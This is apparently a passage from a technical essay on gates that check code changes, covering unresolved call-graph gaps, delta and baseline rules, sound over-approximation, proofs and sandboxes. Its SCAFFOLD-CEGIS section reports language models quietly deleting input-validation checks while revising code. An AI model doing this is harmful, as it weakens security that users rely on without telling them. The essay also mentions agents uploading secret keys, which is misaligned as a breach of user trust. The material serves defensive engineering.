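The other half of the study covers real files, and its results are much messier. Of the 74 files that Zhang's reference analysis could not resolve, 47 came from Fastify (a web server framework), 18 from Vite (a build tool), 8 from Vue (an interface framework) and 1 from tRPC (a library for connecting programs).

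In some of these files, the source code alone does not determine what counts as a dependency. Five of the unknown files test types, which are labels for the kind of data a value holds. They contain 18 imports, and the compiler can drop an import that the finished program doesn't need. When Zhang compiled the files, five imports remained with one setting off, and all 18 remained with it on. A gate that forbids one of the other 13 would have to account for which setting the project uses and whether the gate's policy covers the source or the finished program.

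Zhang ran the gate 120 times on the full source of the four projects, and it abstained every time. The scanner had left 189 references unresolved in Fastify, 131 in Vite, 54 in Vue and 1 in tRPC, and it also had trouble reading some of tRPC's code. A later repair to the scanner did not change the outcome for any of the four. The gate could pass changes only after Zhang limited it to small parts of Vue (16 source files) and Fastify (33).

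These 120 abstentions are the best argument for tolerating old gaps, because a gate that requires a gap-free scan is useless on all four of these well-maintained projects.

### How far constructed scenarios reach

A constructed scenario can refute a rule. One swap that passes a count rule shows that the rule allows swaps, without any need for a sample of real changes.

The scores themselves mean less, because they depend on the researcher's mix of scenarios. Each kind of change makes up an eighth of the total, so a rule that always misses one kind loses 12.5 points. The count rule would have scored far worse if the mix had included four kinds of swap, and better if it had included none. When Zhang resampled the kinds of change to see how much the choice mattered, the interval for the shrinking rule's advantage over the fixed baseline ran from 0 to 37.5 points. The scenarios also don't measure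 how often real authors swap or restore violations.

The test cases also tested the scanner very little. The gate scored 480 with or without its check on the evidence, so no verdict in the set depended on noticing that a scan was incomplete. The version with the weakened scanner still scored 420, although that scanner had found only 112 of 817 dependencies in Zhang's original comparison on real files. A gate could therefore miss about six in seven dependencies in real code and still get seven in eight verdicts right in this test.

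Another of Zhang's experiments shows how a perfect score can mislead. The original gate rejected all 60 deliberately faulty inputs and accepted all 60 valid ones, but every valid input consisted of the same single line of code. When Zhang tried nine cases outside the test set, the gate wrongly passed all nine.

### New harm through an old gap

A tolerated violation is a problem the team has seen and accepted for now, such as `orders` importing the database code today and still importing it tomorrow. A gap, by contrast, is a question nobody has answered, and the answer can change while the gap remains unchanged.

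Let *U* be the set of unresolved calls after a change and *U*₀ the recorded set from before. A rule against new gaps passes the change if *U* \ *U*₀ is empty. In the registry example, both sets contain the same five calls, although the one in the request handler can now run `delete_records`. The baseline records that the call exists but not what it can do, so the shrinking rule, the count rule and the fixed list all pass the change.

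A change can do the same harm without altering what the gap does. Suppose nobody adds the "cleanup" entry, and the registry still lists only `export_records`. A different author then edits that function:

```
def export_records(request):
    write_file(request)
    if request.move:
        delete_records(request)      # the added line
```

The new call names its target, so the scanner resolves it and draws an arrow from `export_records` to `delete_records`. Public requests reach `export_records` only through the unresolved call, where the scanner draws no arrow. The scan therefore misses the new path from public requests to `delete_records`. The old gap, the registry file and everything else the handler reads are unchanged.

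A gate can safely pass a change despite an old gap only if there is evidence that the change does not affect what the gap can run and does not make any function beyond the gap more dangerous. The scan does not provide that evidence. A rule that tolerates the gap without it treats the gap as irrelevant to every future change.

### Old alarms with new causes

Tools that search for bugs have a related problem, and researchers have measured it. An analyser may raise the same alarm at the same line before and after a change, but for a different reason. Heo, in *Interactive and Continuous Program Reasoning*, gives an example from a program that compares two sound files. In simplified form:

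```
# before
bytes = min(size_1, size_2, 529200)

# after
limit = seconds * rate               # the user supplies "seconds"
bytes = min(size_1, size_2, limit)

# both versions
buffer = malloc(2 * bytes)           # alarm in both versions
```

The last line reserves memory. In the old version, a constant capped the amount. In the new version, the cap is a product that includes a number from the user, and that product can overflow (exceed the largest value the variable can hold). The alarm was already present in the old version, so a plain comparison of the two versions hides it just as it becomes important.

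Heo's system, Drake, examines how the analyser derived each alarm. An alarm follows from a chain of smaller facts, such as "a value read on line 7 reaches line 19". Drake marks each basic fact as old if both versions contain it and as new otherwise. A conclusion that uses at least one new fact has a new derivation. Drake checks whether an alarm has a new derivation, not whether the alarm itself is new. This alarm has one. Drake then ranks the alarms by how likely each is to be a real problem connected with the change. A person inspects the top one and labels it true or false, and Drake ranks the rest again.

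Heo, Raghothaman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuously Reasoning about Programs using Differential Bayesian Inference*, tested Drake on ten widely used C programs with 26 known bugs. Users had to inspect an average of 30 alarms per program to find all the bugs, or 85 with the same ranking method but no comparison between versions. Hiding the alarms that matched old ones left 118 to inspect and missed 4 of the 26 bugs.

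Drake also has a faster mode that gives up its safeguards against missing a bug. According to results that Heo presented before publication, this mode missed three of the six bugs in shntool, an audio program, and the only bug in the search tool grep. On the other eight programs, it found every bug after 170 inspections in total, compared with 269 for the safer mode, so a team that looked only at those eight would have concluded that the faster mode doesn't miss bugs.

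In the 32 versions that Muske and Serebrenik studied, a cautious analysis identified 4,773 alarms that were either new or possibly affected by the latest changes. Only 376 were new, so a gate that reported only new alarms would have hidden the other 4,397. Many of those were probably harmless, because the analysis counts an alarm as affected whenever it cannot rule out a connection. One program also produced most of the alarms in the sample. In a larger evaluation, Muske and Serebrenik classified about half of the possibly affected alarms as more likely to be false than the rest.

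They also state that hiding the old alarms a change does not affect is safe only if somebody has inspected every alarm on the previous version and fixed the real problems. A baseline of gaps fails this condition almost by definition, because it lists gaps that nobody has settled.

Comparing derivations would not fix the registry gate, because Drake compares the analyser's conclusions, and the scanner produced none about the handler's call. An analyser that treated registry entries as possible targets would do better, but by closing the gap rather than tolerating it.

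### Changes that hide code from the scanner

A change can reduce the number of gaps and still make the program riskier. Suppose two of the five unresolved calls are in different parts of the program, and an author merges them into one shared helper function that looks up a name and calls whatever it finds. The scan now shows four gaps instead of five. But if the helper searches both of the old tables, each part of the program can also run functions that only the other could run before. A rule based on the count would accept this change as an improvement. A rule based on names would flag the new call in the helper, but it would miss a change that moved the request handler into a kind of file that the scanner doesn't read, because the gap would disappear from the list with no new entry to replace it.

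Violations can disappear in the same way. If an author replaces a forbidden import with a lookup by name, the scanner no longer detects the dependency, and a shrinking baseline records the violation as fixed. A rule against new gaps would catch this only if the scanner reported the lookup as unresolved, which the tools that Rafieian and colleagues examined do not do. Zhang's evidence check rejected all six constructed cases in which a scan covered different files from those the gate expected, but it cannot help with files that the expected scope never included.

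*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this problem in code that language models revise repeatedly. GPT-4o revised small programs over ten rounds, and in 43.7 percent of the sequences a scanner found more vulnerabilities in the last version than in the first. The obvious remedy is a delta rule, which rejects any revision with new scanner findings. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with six alternatives, using GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions for weaknesses that a scanner would miss, such as deleted safety checks.

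| Protection | Sequences with more serious scanner findings | Sequences with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Model criticises its own work | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| No new scanner findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner together | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner rule was perfect by its own measure, but a fifth of its sequences still ended with more hidden weaknesses. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for simpler code and the model deletes a function that checks user input. The scanner misses this because it looks for known dangerous patterns, and deleting a check doesn't create one.

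Chen and colleagues conclude that the scanner rule was worse than having no gate, perhaps because a clean scan led the model to make larger rewrites. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages suggest that each method was tested on 96 sequences. If so, the comparison is between 20 sequences and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also changed slightly less code in total with the scanner rule than without it. The table does support the more modest conclusion that a clean comparison of scans is little evidence that the code is free of damage the scanner cannot detect.

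The full framework accepts a revision only if it meets four conditions:

1. Every test passes.
2. The combined number of critical and high-severity findings rises by no more than a threshold, which the researchers set to zero. The risk per thousand lines of code must also stay within a set tolerance of its previous value.
3. The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within set limits.
4. The program still contains its "anchors", which are pieces of code that the framework has identified as important for security. They include functions that check input on its way to a dangerous operation. Losing a critical anchor means immediate rejection, losing a high-priority one means another attempt, and losing a lesser one brings only a warning.

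The second condition is a count rule, so a revision can swap one serious vulnerability for another. It also measures risk per line, so a program that doubles in length can double its total risk score without raising its risk per line. This leaves room for new findings of medium severity.

The anchors probably account for much of the difference in hidden weaknesses, because they require something to be present. The gate can catch a deleted check because it is missing, even if the scanner doesn't flag the deletion as dangerous. The framework takes its anchors from the last accepted version, so a revision cannot remove a check and its anchor together. But the list of anchors can weaken over time, because the framework lowers an anchor's priority if revisions repeatedly break it and the gate eventually accepts the change.

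With this protection, the full framework completed 77 percent of the requested revisions, while the unprotected model completed all of them. The results come from 24 small tasks, and the figures for hidden weaknesses depend on one model's judgement. Even so, the drop from 20.8 to 2.1 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### What "no new gaps" establishes

As long as the scanner reports its gaps, a rule against new ones keeps the list of places the evidence doesn't cover from growing. The rule blocks a change that adds an unresolved call while the author still remembers what the call is for and can often replace it with something the scanner can follow. If the team also uses a shrinking baseline, nobody can quietly undo that work later. A project like tRPC, with one unresolved reference, could soon empty its list, while Fastify, with 189, would take much longer.

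This use follows the one-way rule because a new gap adds scrutiny, but treating the absence of new gaps as a reason to pass would break the rule.

Years without an incident are evidence about the old program, and they can justify leaving an old gap in place. They cannot show that a new change won't affect how the gap behaves. The request handler's unresolved call was harmless for years because the registry listed nothing dangerous, until a change added `delete_records`.

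### Verification modulo versions

A much better defence of delta rules starts from the fact that matching old and new alarms is unreliable. *Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) describes how a tool that hides old alarms by line number can go wrong. If a programmer inserts a new faulty check on line 10 and pushes an old one down to line 11, the tool hides the new alarm and reports the old one again. The paper's method instead records what the old version needed from code the analyser could not see, and checks whether the new version needs anything more.

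Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, in which the analyser knows nothing about the function `g`:

```
# old version
y = g()
assert y > 0          # alarm: g might return zero or less

# new version
y = g()
y = y - 2
assert y > 0          # same text, so text matching hides the alarm
```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false, so `g` must have returned a positive number in every run of the old version that finished without an error. The method adds this necessary condition to the new version as an assumption. The analyser still raises an alarm, because `g` could return 1, which would make `y` negative. If the change had added 2 instead of subtracting it, the assumption would have been enough to prove the assertion, so there would have been no alarm.

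Logozzo and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. A run is good if it ends without a failed assertion, and *C* is a condition on the unseen code that holds in every good run of the old version. If the new version has no failing run in which *C* holds, then it is correct relative to the old version, meaning that it will not fail when the unseen code behaves as it did in the old version's good runs.

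They also prove a counterpart for finding bugs. A sufficient condition guarantees that the old version never fails. If the new version can fail while that condition holds, the change has introduced a regression, because the new version needs more from its surroundings than the old one did.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The analyser must consider every possible run, so that finding no failure means there is none.
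- The recorded condition may be weaker than the exact one but not stronger. A weaker condition produces extra alarms, while a stronger one could hide a real failure.
- The tool must match each condition to the right place in the new version. Logozzo and colleagues do this by function name, so a new or renamed function gets no assumptions from the old version and its alarms stay visible.

On three projects in ActorFx, an open-source Microsoft framework, the method reduced 826 alarms to 226, a drop of 72.6 percent. The researchers removed the rest in a couple of hours by adding 153 explicit statements of what the code should do, and found some bugs along the way. In a second, private Microsoft code base, they concentrated on functions that had changed between two versions, and the method removed more than half of the alarms there. They had previously used a baseline that matched alarms by their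 text for more than five years, and had concluded that it hid too many alarms, including interesting ones.

The guarantee is relative to the earlier version, so an old bug can survive. If `g` sometimes returns zero, both versions fail. In the extreme case, a function that can never finish without an error has no good runs. Its necessary condition is "false", so any later version counts as correct relative to it, which is another vacuous pass. A relative guarantee still suits the gate in the registry example, because its rule blocks only changes that create a new path to `delete_records`.

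Applied to that gate, the method would catch one of the two harmful changes. In the old program's good runs, the handler's unresolved call never ran a function that led to `delete_records`, though it could run `export_records`. The method carries that condition into the version where `export_records` calls `delete_records`. An analyser that considers every target the condition allows will follow the call to `export_records`, find the new path to `delete_records` and raise an alarm.

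The registry line would get through. The condition carried over from the old version rules out `delete_records` as a target of the handler's call, but the change has made that condition false. The method would not detect this, because it assumes the condition is true. Logozzo and colleagues compare these conditions to promises about a function's result that need not be proved from the function's own code. The same thing would happen in the earlier example if a change allowed `g` to return zero.

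The method is therefore safe for a gap only if the change cannot alter the code or data that determines what happens there. Much of the unseen code in ActorFx was in outside libraries. If a project pins each library to an exact version, an ordinary change to the project's own code cannot alter the libraries. An old gap of that kind can stay on the baseline while the analyser checks that each new version relies on the unseen code no more than the previous version did. Any change that updates the library or alters the registry file requires a new review of the gap.

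## Static analysis: assume the worst about what is unresolved

When a static analyser cannot tell which function a call will run, the standard approach, called over-approximation, is to assume that the call could run any function the analyser cannot rule out. The gate then looks for forbidden paths in the larger graph that results.

*Total Recall?*, by Helm, Keidel and colleagues, defines a program's true call graph as every call in every possible run from its starting points. The paper points out that computing this graph is undecidable, so some error is unavoidable, but a designer can choose the direction of the errors. Let *T* again be the set of real links, and let *C* be a graph that may contain extra links but leaves out no real one, so that *T* ⊆ *C*. Every path in *T* is then also in *C*, so if *C* has no path from a public request to `delete_records`, neither does the program. An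 analysis that guarantees *T* ⊆ *C* is called sound.

### The registry line on the larger graph

In the registry example, the gate would proceed as follows:

1. List the calls that the scanner could not resolve. There are five.
2. For each call, list every function it could run. Without further information, that means all 200.
3. Draw an arrow from each call to each of its possible targets, which adds 1,000 arrows.
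4. Search for a path from public requests to `delete_records`.

The search succeeds because the handler's call now has an arrow to `delete_records`. The gap is relevant, so the gate holds the registry line. It would also hold the line in world B, where the line is harmless, because the two scans are still identical. With over-approximation, we accept that false alarm to avoid a false pass in world A.

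The gate blocks only new paths, so it would pass the registry line if a designer built the larger graph for both the old and new programs and compared the two. The old program's larger graph already has an arrow from the handler to `delete_records`, so the comparison would find no new path.

The gate should instead compare the larger graph of the new version with only the confirmed links of the old one. It will then find every path that is really new, because the larger graph includes all the real links in the new version, and a path that didn't exist in the old version can't appear among its confirmed links.

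### Counting the harmless changes

Suppose a team considers 100 changes to the program. Two are the harmful ones from earlier, the registry line and the edit that makes `export_records` call `delete_records`. The other 98 are harmless, though three add a call to `delete_records` inside `export_records` behind a condition that no public request can meet. The other four unresolved calls are in maintenance code that `export_records` never reaches.

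The number of harmless changes that the gate holds depends on what it knows about the handler's call:

| Limit on the handler's call | Functions it may run | Harmful changes held | Harmless changes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 of 2 | 98 of 98 |
| Matching types | 40 | 2 of 2 | 98 of 98 |
| Contents of the registry file | 1, or 2 with the registry line | 2 of 2 | 3 of 98 |
| Enforced allow-list | 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 99 |

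With no limit, the graph includes the arrow to `delete_records` whatever the change does, so the gate holds every change, including the spelling correction. Over-approximation on its own is therefore no better than abstaining at every gap. Its advantage is that trusted facts, and only trusted facts, can remove arrows from the larger graph.

Types are one source of such facts. If the compiler guarantees that the handler's call can run only functions that accept a request, and 40 functions do, the analyser can safely drop the other 160. This makes the graph much smaller but doesn't exempt anything from the gate, because `delete_records` also accepts a request and so stays in the graph.

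The registry file is more useful. If the analyser can prove that the handler runs only functions listed there and that nothing adds entries while the program is running, the possible targets are the entries in the proposed version of the file. The author can edit that file but can't use it to hide a target, because the program reads the same entries as the analyser. This resolves the call and releases 95 of the 98 harmless changes. The other three stay on hold because a call graph records which functions can call which others, but not under what conditions.

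An allow-list goes further by restricting what the program can do. If the handler checks every function against a fixed list containing only `export_records`, it will refuse a public request named "cleanup". The gate can then pass the registry line, which is now harmless, and still hold the harmful edit to `export_records`. It can also release the spelling correction without knowing what reads the help pages, because no word that reaches the lookup can make the handler run an unlisted function. This works only if the change cannot alter the list or bypass the check.

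### Why practical analysers leave things out

Over-approximation is well understood, but analysers don't use it throughout. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits and colleagues write that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they know of deliberately makes some unsound choices. Their designers usually know how to handle the difficult features soundly, but choose not to because the results would be too imprecise to use or would take too long to compute.

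A JavaScript object is a table of named properties, and a program can compute a property's name while running. In the statement `x[p] = y`, the value of `p` determines which property of `x` receives `y`. Laursen, Xu and Møller (2024) explain in *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* that if an analyser doesn't know `p`, the conservative choice is to assume that `y` may end up in every property of `x`. Express, a popular library for web servers, uses such statements to set up its own functions. A conservative analyser then cannot tell those functions apart, so a call to one appears able to run any of them. Including calls that cannot happen leads the analyser to infer more of them elsewhere, and the analysis becomes too slow and imprecise for large programs. Many analysers therefore ignore these statements and miss the real calls.

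Livshits and colleagues coined the word "soundy" for an analysis that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores a few features that experts know about. One such feature is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. A practical analyser may assume that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so a result that is "sound except for `eval`" may have an exception in almost every program.

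Livshits and colleagues argue that many uses, including security analysis, can tolerate unsoundness. This is reasonable for a tool that looks for bugs, since finding half of them is better than finding none, but not for a gate that passes a change because the analyser found no path. Livshits and colleagues also ask researchers to say clearly what their analyses ignore, and a gate can use that information. If an analyser reports every place where a program uses `eval`, the gate can treat each one as a gap.

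### How much call graphs miss

Like Rafieian and colleagues, other researchers measure omissions by comparing static graphs with the calls they observe at run time. A call that appears only at run time is definitely missing from the graph, but a predicted call that nobody observed may still be possible. The comparison therefore gives a minimum for what the graph leaves out.

On Android, that minimum is high. Samhi, Just and colleagues (*Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, 2024) ran 13 analysis tools on 1,000 apps and exercised each app with random inputs for five minutes. On average, the tools missed 61 percent of the methods (functions belonging to a class) that ran. Even the loosest algorithm missed at least 40 percent, according to the paper's summary, though the paper's recall figures imply a third in the best case. The random inputs reached only 8 percent of the average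 app's methods, so the tools may also have missed many methods that never ran.

The loosest algorithm, class hierarchy analysis, assumes that a call can run any method that fits the declared type of the object. The most precise one tested, SPARK, tracks which objects could actually reach the call. For 126 apps that every tool could analyse, the tool FlowDroid produced these results with each:

| Algorithm in FlowDroid | Average links in the graph | Average executed methods missed |
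|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 399,975 | 1,294 |
| SPARK | 15,250 | 1,965 |

The looser algorithm drew 26 times as many links as the stricter one but still missed about two thirds as many methods, mainly because Android itself calls many of an app's methods. Roughly one in six of the methods that ran had no caller in the app's code. Over-approximating every unresolved call would not find these methods, because the app's code never calls them. A sound graph also needs a complete list of the places where outside code can enter the program.

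*Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (Islam and Guan, 2026) examines methods that acquire or may disclose sensitive data. Across 261 apps, the two tools that used class hierarchy analysis, Gator and NatiDroid, included a median of about 95 percent of the sensitive methods recorded at run time, while FlowDroid with SPARK included 37 percent. Gator's graphs were large, with a median of 1.67 million links, and it produced no graph for 30 percent of a larger set of 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory. A method's presence in a graph also doesn't show that the links leading to it are correct. In Samhi and colleagues' study, however, Gator was among the tools that missed the most. The two studies used different apps and measures, so a team has to test its own configuration rather than rely on a tool's reputation.

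In *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022), Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues traced missing links to the language features that caused them. After they repaired the analyser's handling of built-in functions, computed property names accounted for 70 percent of the problem. A simple example is `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`, which calls a function whose name the program assembles from two pieces. Real programs compute the names in many different ways, so no single repair would fix most of them. Types can't narrow the targets either, because JavaScript allows any function to receive any number of arguments.

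Laursen and colleagues recover some of these calls by running parts of the program in advance and giving the analyser the property names observed during those runs. On 36 projects, the share of observed calls that appeared in the graph rose from 75.9 to 88.1 percent. These hints can be wrong because the method forces functions to run in situations that might never occur, but a wrong hint only adds a link. A gate can therefore use the hints under the one-way rule even though they are untrusted, but it still can't treat the resulting graph as complete.

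### A registry in a real program

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, found a close counterpart of the registry example in asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. Its main function maps each subcommand, such as "play" or "record", to a class, which it looks up and runs when a user types the command. The researchers' tool, which uses the Joern analyser, could not follow the lookup and classified 123 of the program's 134 functions as unreachable. But 113 of those ran when the researchers exercised the program, and the project's own test script alone ran 86.

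The error rate doesn't apply to Python programs in general, because asciinema and a second program were chosen for disagreements between Joern's graph and one drawn by hand. The distribution of the errors is more informative. Adding four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable, because each link led to a large part of the program. Reaching all 113 took 50 links.

The researchers also tested a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when the graph looks incomplete around a function, based on signals such as whether the function has any links and how sparse the graph is in the function's file. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts but none of the five that concerned possible security flaws. The missing links were often several calls away, in parts of the graph that looked normal.

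### When more precision adds links

Choosing an analyser's loosest setting may not produce a sound call graph. In theory, a more precise setting only removes links that can't occur, so the loosest graph should contain all the others. In *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026) found that this often wasn't true when they tested four widely used frameworks (Soot, SootUp, WALA and Doop) on a benchmark of more than 125 Java programs.

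In WALA, the clearest case, a more precise setting distinguishes objects by where the program created them. Turning it on produced 516 comparisons that broke the expected order, and the graphs with and without it were only 39 percent similar on average. The setting also activated code that estimates which classes a program might load by name, while the default ignored most such loads. In SootUp, the less precise of two algorithms ignored lambdas (unnamed functions that a program passes as values), while the more precise one resolved them.

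Some of the added links may not be real, and Zhong and colleagues had no complete record of the true calls to check them against. Still, the result shows that using the loosest setting is not enough to make an analysis sound. A gate's designers need to know how its analyser treats each difficult feature.

### Verdicts that name their assumptions

If an analyser has to take shortcuts, it can at least record them with its verdict. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012), in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, demonstrate this with a short function, simplified here:

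```
# c.value and d.value are whole numbers other than zero
if same_sign(c.value, d.value):
    c.value = -1 * c.value
return c.value * d.value             # should always be negative
```

The result can be positive if `c` and `d` are the same object, because changing the sign of one then changes both. It can also be positive if a product is too large for the computer's number format and wraps around to the wrong sign. Clousot, a checker for C# programs, reports no errors because it assumes neither situation occurs. A programmer who doesn't know about these assumptions can't tell what the clean report means.

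Under the method of Christakis and colleagues, the checker writes down three assumptions: *a*₁, that `c` and `d` are different objects, and *a*₂ and *a*₃, that the two multiplications do not overflow. It then marks the result as verified under those assumptions. What remains to be shown is

(*a*₁ ∧ *a*₂ ∧ *a*₃) ∨ (result < 0),

meaning that either all three assumptions hold or the result is negative anyway. Another checker can try to prove this, a test generator can try to break it, or a reviewer can concentrate on the three assumptions. A test generator called Pex found only the same-object error in the original program. With the assumptions written in, it found both errors.

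For the registry program, the verdict would be "pass, if the handler's unresolved call never leads to `delete_records`". The gate should treat this as "unknown" and give the condition to someone who can check it. A test that sends a public request named "cleanup" would refute the condition in world A. Passing tests would not prove it in world B, because an untried name might still lead to `delete_records`. To release the change without accepting some risk, the gate needs a proof or a reviewer who has read the handler.

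This method relies on the checker to list all its shortcuts, and Christakis and colleagues note that it does not cover accidental bugs in the checker. The listed assumptions can also contradict each other. If no possible run satisfies them all, the pass is vacuous, because any claim is true under those assumptions. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), which concerns small drones, describes a simple safeguard in which the tool inserts, after each assumption, a statement that always fails. If the tool finds no run that reaches the failure, the assumptions have ruled out every run, and it warns the user.

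### Proofs from an untrusted author

A gate can also let an untrusted supplier resolve what the analysis could not, provided the supplier gives a proof that the gate can check. George Necula described this idea in "Proof-Carrying Code" (1997). The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. A small checker then checks the proof against the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof will fail the check.

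In the registry example, a coding agent could submit a set *S* of functions with the claim that public requests can never lead outside it. The checker would verify three conditions:

1. *S* contains the request handler.
2. Every call made by a function in *S* goes to a function in *S*.
3. *S* does not contain `delete_records`.

If all three hold, a chain of calls starting at the handler can never leave *S*, so it can't reach `delete_records`. Finding a suitable *S* may be difficult, but checking one requires only a pass through its functions.

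The unresolved call makes the second condition harder to check. In world B, the agent would also have to prove that the handler's table lists only export functions and that nothing can alter the table. In world A, no valid proof exists because the handler can run `delete_records`. A proof can distinguish the two worlds because the checker reads the program's code, which contains more information than the scan.

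The gate still has to trust the checker and its rules for what each line of code does. It must also generate the conditions itself, because an author who chose them could prove something true but irrelevant.

Proofs have been laborious to write, but AI agents may now make them easier. *VERDICT* (2026) describes agents that write formal specifications for C functions and submit them to Frama-C, an established verification tool. If an agent's code calls a function that has no specification yet, the agent writes a provisional one and continues. A gate should treat the result as conditional until Frama-C has verified the provisional specifications too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends that AI models generate candidates and conventional tools establish whether they are correct.

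### Restricting what the gap can do

Sometimes nobody can prove what a call will do, because it depends on values that exist only at run time. A team can then restrict the call while the program runs, as the allow-list does.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the external programs, or tools, that AI agents use. One example is a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention. Static analysis of the tool's code can discover both effects, but it can't determine which file the tool will write, because the agent supplies the name with each request. An analyser that assumes the worst must treat every file on the computer as a possible target, so a gate would reject the tool even when the agent only wants to edit a file in the user's project.

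Their design combines the analysis with small sandboxes (barriers that block forbidden operations):

1. The tool's developer wraps each operation that affects the outside world in a sandbox.
2. Static analysis lists the tool's possible effects. It also checks that every relevant operation is inside a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the sandbox's settings.
3. When an agent requests the tool, a trusted program on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy and sends settings for that request, such as "write only inside this folder".
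4. The sandbox checks the actual file name just before the write and blocks it if it breaks the policy.

Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the agent did what the user intended and another in which it did something unwanted, such as uploading a secret key.

| Protection | Intended actions allowed | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
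| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox for everything | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios can show how the mechanisms differ, but not how often each would succeed in practice. The prototype also assumes that somebody has supplied the right policy for every request, and it trusts the sandbox code, the user's side of the system and the machine that runs the tool. The full design would need special hardware support to confirm that a remote server is running the code that the analyser examined. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects easier to find. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript.

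In the registry program, the team could also revoke the delete permission of the database account that serves public requests. This would stop both harmful changes even if the scanner had missed the handler. The gate would then have to rely on the database to enforce this restriction and check that the change under review can't restore the permission.

Such a restriction produces an error message instead of a possible disaster, but errors cause problems too. Adam and colleagues point out that blocking the last step of a longer task can leave the earlier steps half finished.

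### If people switch the gate off

The practical objection is that a gate that assumes the worst will hold so many harmless changes that the team will switch it off. Adam and colleagues themselves expect users to disable blanket restrictions quickly. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that researchers once assumed nobody would use an analyser with many false alarms.

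There is some evidence that people can adapt. O'Callahan noticed that developers in some fields accepted high false alarm rates because the tools found bugs that people missed. Slides from a 2018 talk, published by Frama-C, describe the first few months with sound verification tools as "pretty depressing" but report that users eventually learn to work with and trust them. Both accounts are individual practitioners' impressions of people who had chosen demanding tools.

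The objection is right about the crude gate, which held all 98 harmless changes in the example. A team would be justified in switching that gate off. But almost all of those holds came from the handler's unrestricted call, and an allow-list, which takes a few lines of code, reduced them to three. The asciinema results suggest that real programs can be similar, with a few call sites causing much of the uncertainty. *Judge*, a 2019 study of Java frameworks, also reports that users can establish the soundness of their own call graphs with reasonable effort.

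When the gate holds a change, it can help the author by explaining why. A message such as "the call in the request handler could run `delete_records`" shows the author which line to restrict, while "unknown" does not. Fixing that line also prevents the same delay for later changes, whereas approving the change by hand clears only that change.

A team can also limit the worst-case assumption to a few serious rules, such as the one protecting customer records, and use an ordinary soundy analyser for everything else. This works best for programs with few unresolved calls. In a large JavaScript program, where computed names are common and types don't help, the larger graph may stay useless no matter how many calls the team repairs. Run-time restrictions are then the better choice, because they don't require the analyser to find every path.

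If the team still finds that there are too many holds, it can ignore certain gaps and accept the risk. It should then stop promising that the gate makes no false passes, and should list the ignored features in each verdict so that anyone who relies on a pass knows what the gate did not check.

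## Anomaly detection: compare with a reference the change cannot alter

Anomaly detection requires only examples, not the model of what the program can do that static analysis needs. A team collects a reference set of cases it knows to be acceptable, measures how unusual each new case is compared with them, and holds the unusual ones. This suits a gate because the detector doesn't have to resolve any calls, and the team can keep the reference set where the author of a change cannot edit it.

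The detector gives every case a score, which rises the more unusual the case looks. The score could be as simple as the number of files a change touches, or it could come from a large machine-learning model. A raw score of 37 means little by itself, so the gate converts it into a rank among the reference cases, called a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1),

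where *n* is the number of reference cases. If there are 999 reference cases and 4 of them score at least as high as the new change, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A gate that abstains whenever *p* is 0.01 or less would hold this change.

If the new change is ordinary and comes from the same source as the reference cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000. It lands in the top ten 1 percent of the time, so the gate holds at most 1 percent of ordinary changes. This limit applies even if the score cannot distinguish anomalous changes from ordinary ones. It assumes that the reference cases and ordinary new cases are independent draws from the same distribution (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*). The reference set must also be large enough, because *p* can never fall below 1/(*n* + 1). With 50 reference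 cases, the minimum is about 0.02, so a gate with a threshold of 0.01 would never hold anything.

The 1 percent is an average over all the reference sets a team could collect. Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a team has only one set, and an unlucky set can cause too many false alarms for as long as the team uses it. With 999 reference cases, a threshold of 0.01 and no tied scores, the true false alarm rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 percent of reference sets. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the stated rate holds for a chosen share of sets, though the adjusted test may catch fewer real outliers.

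They also warn against pooling p-values to test whether a whole batch is clean. Every p-value depends on the same reference set, so flaws in that set affect all of them together. When the batch has three times as many cases as a large reference set, a standard pooling test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent has a real rate of about 20.5 percent.

### A limit on the wrong error

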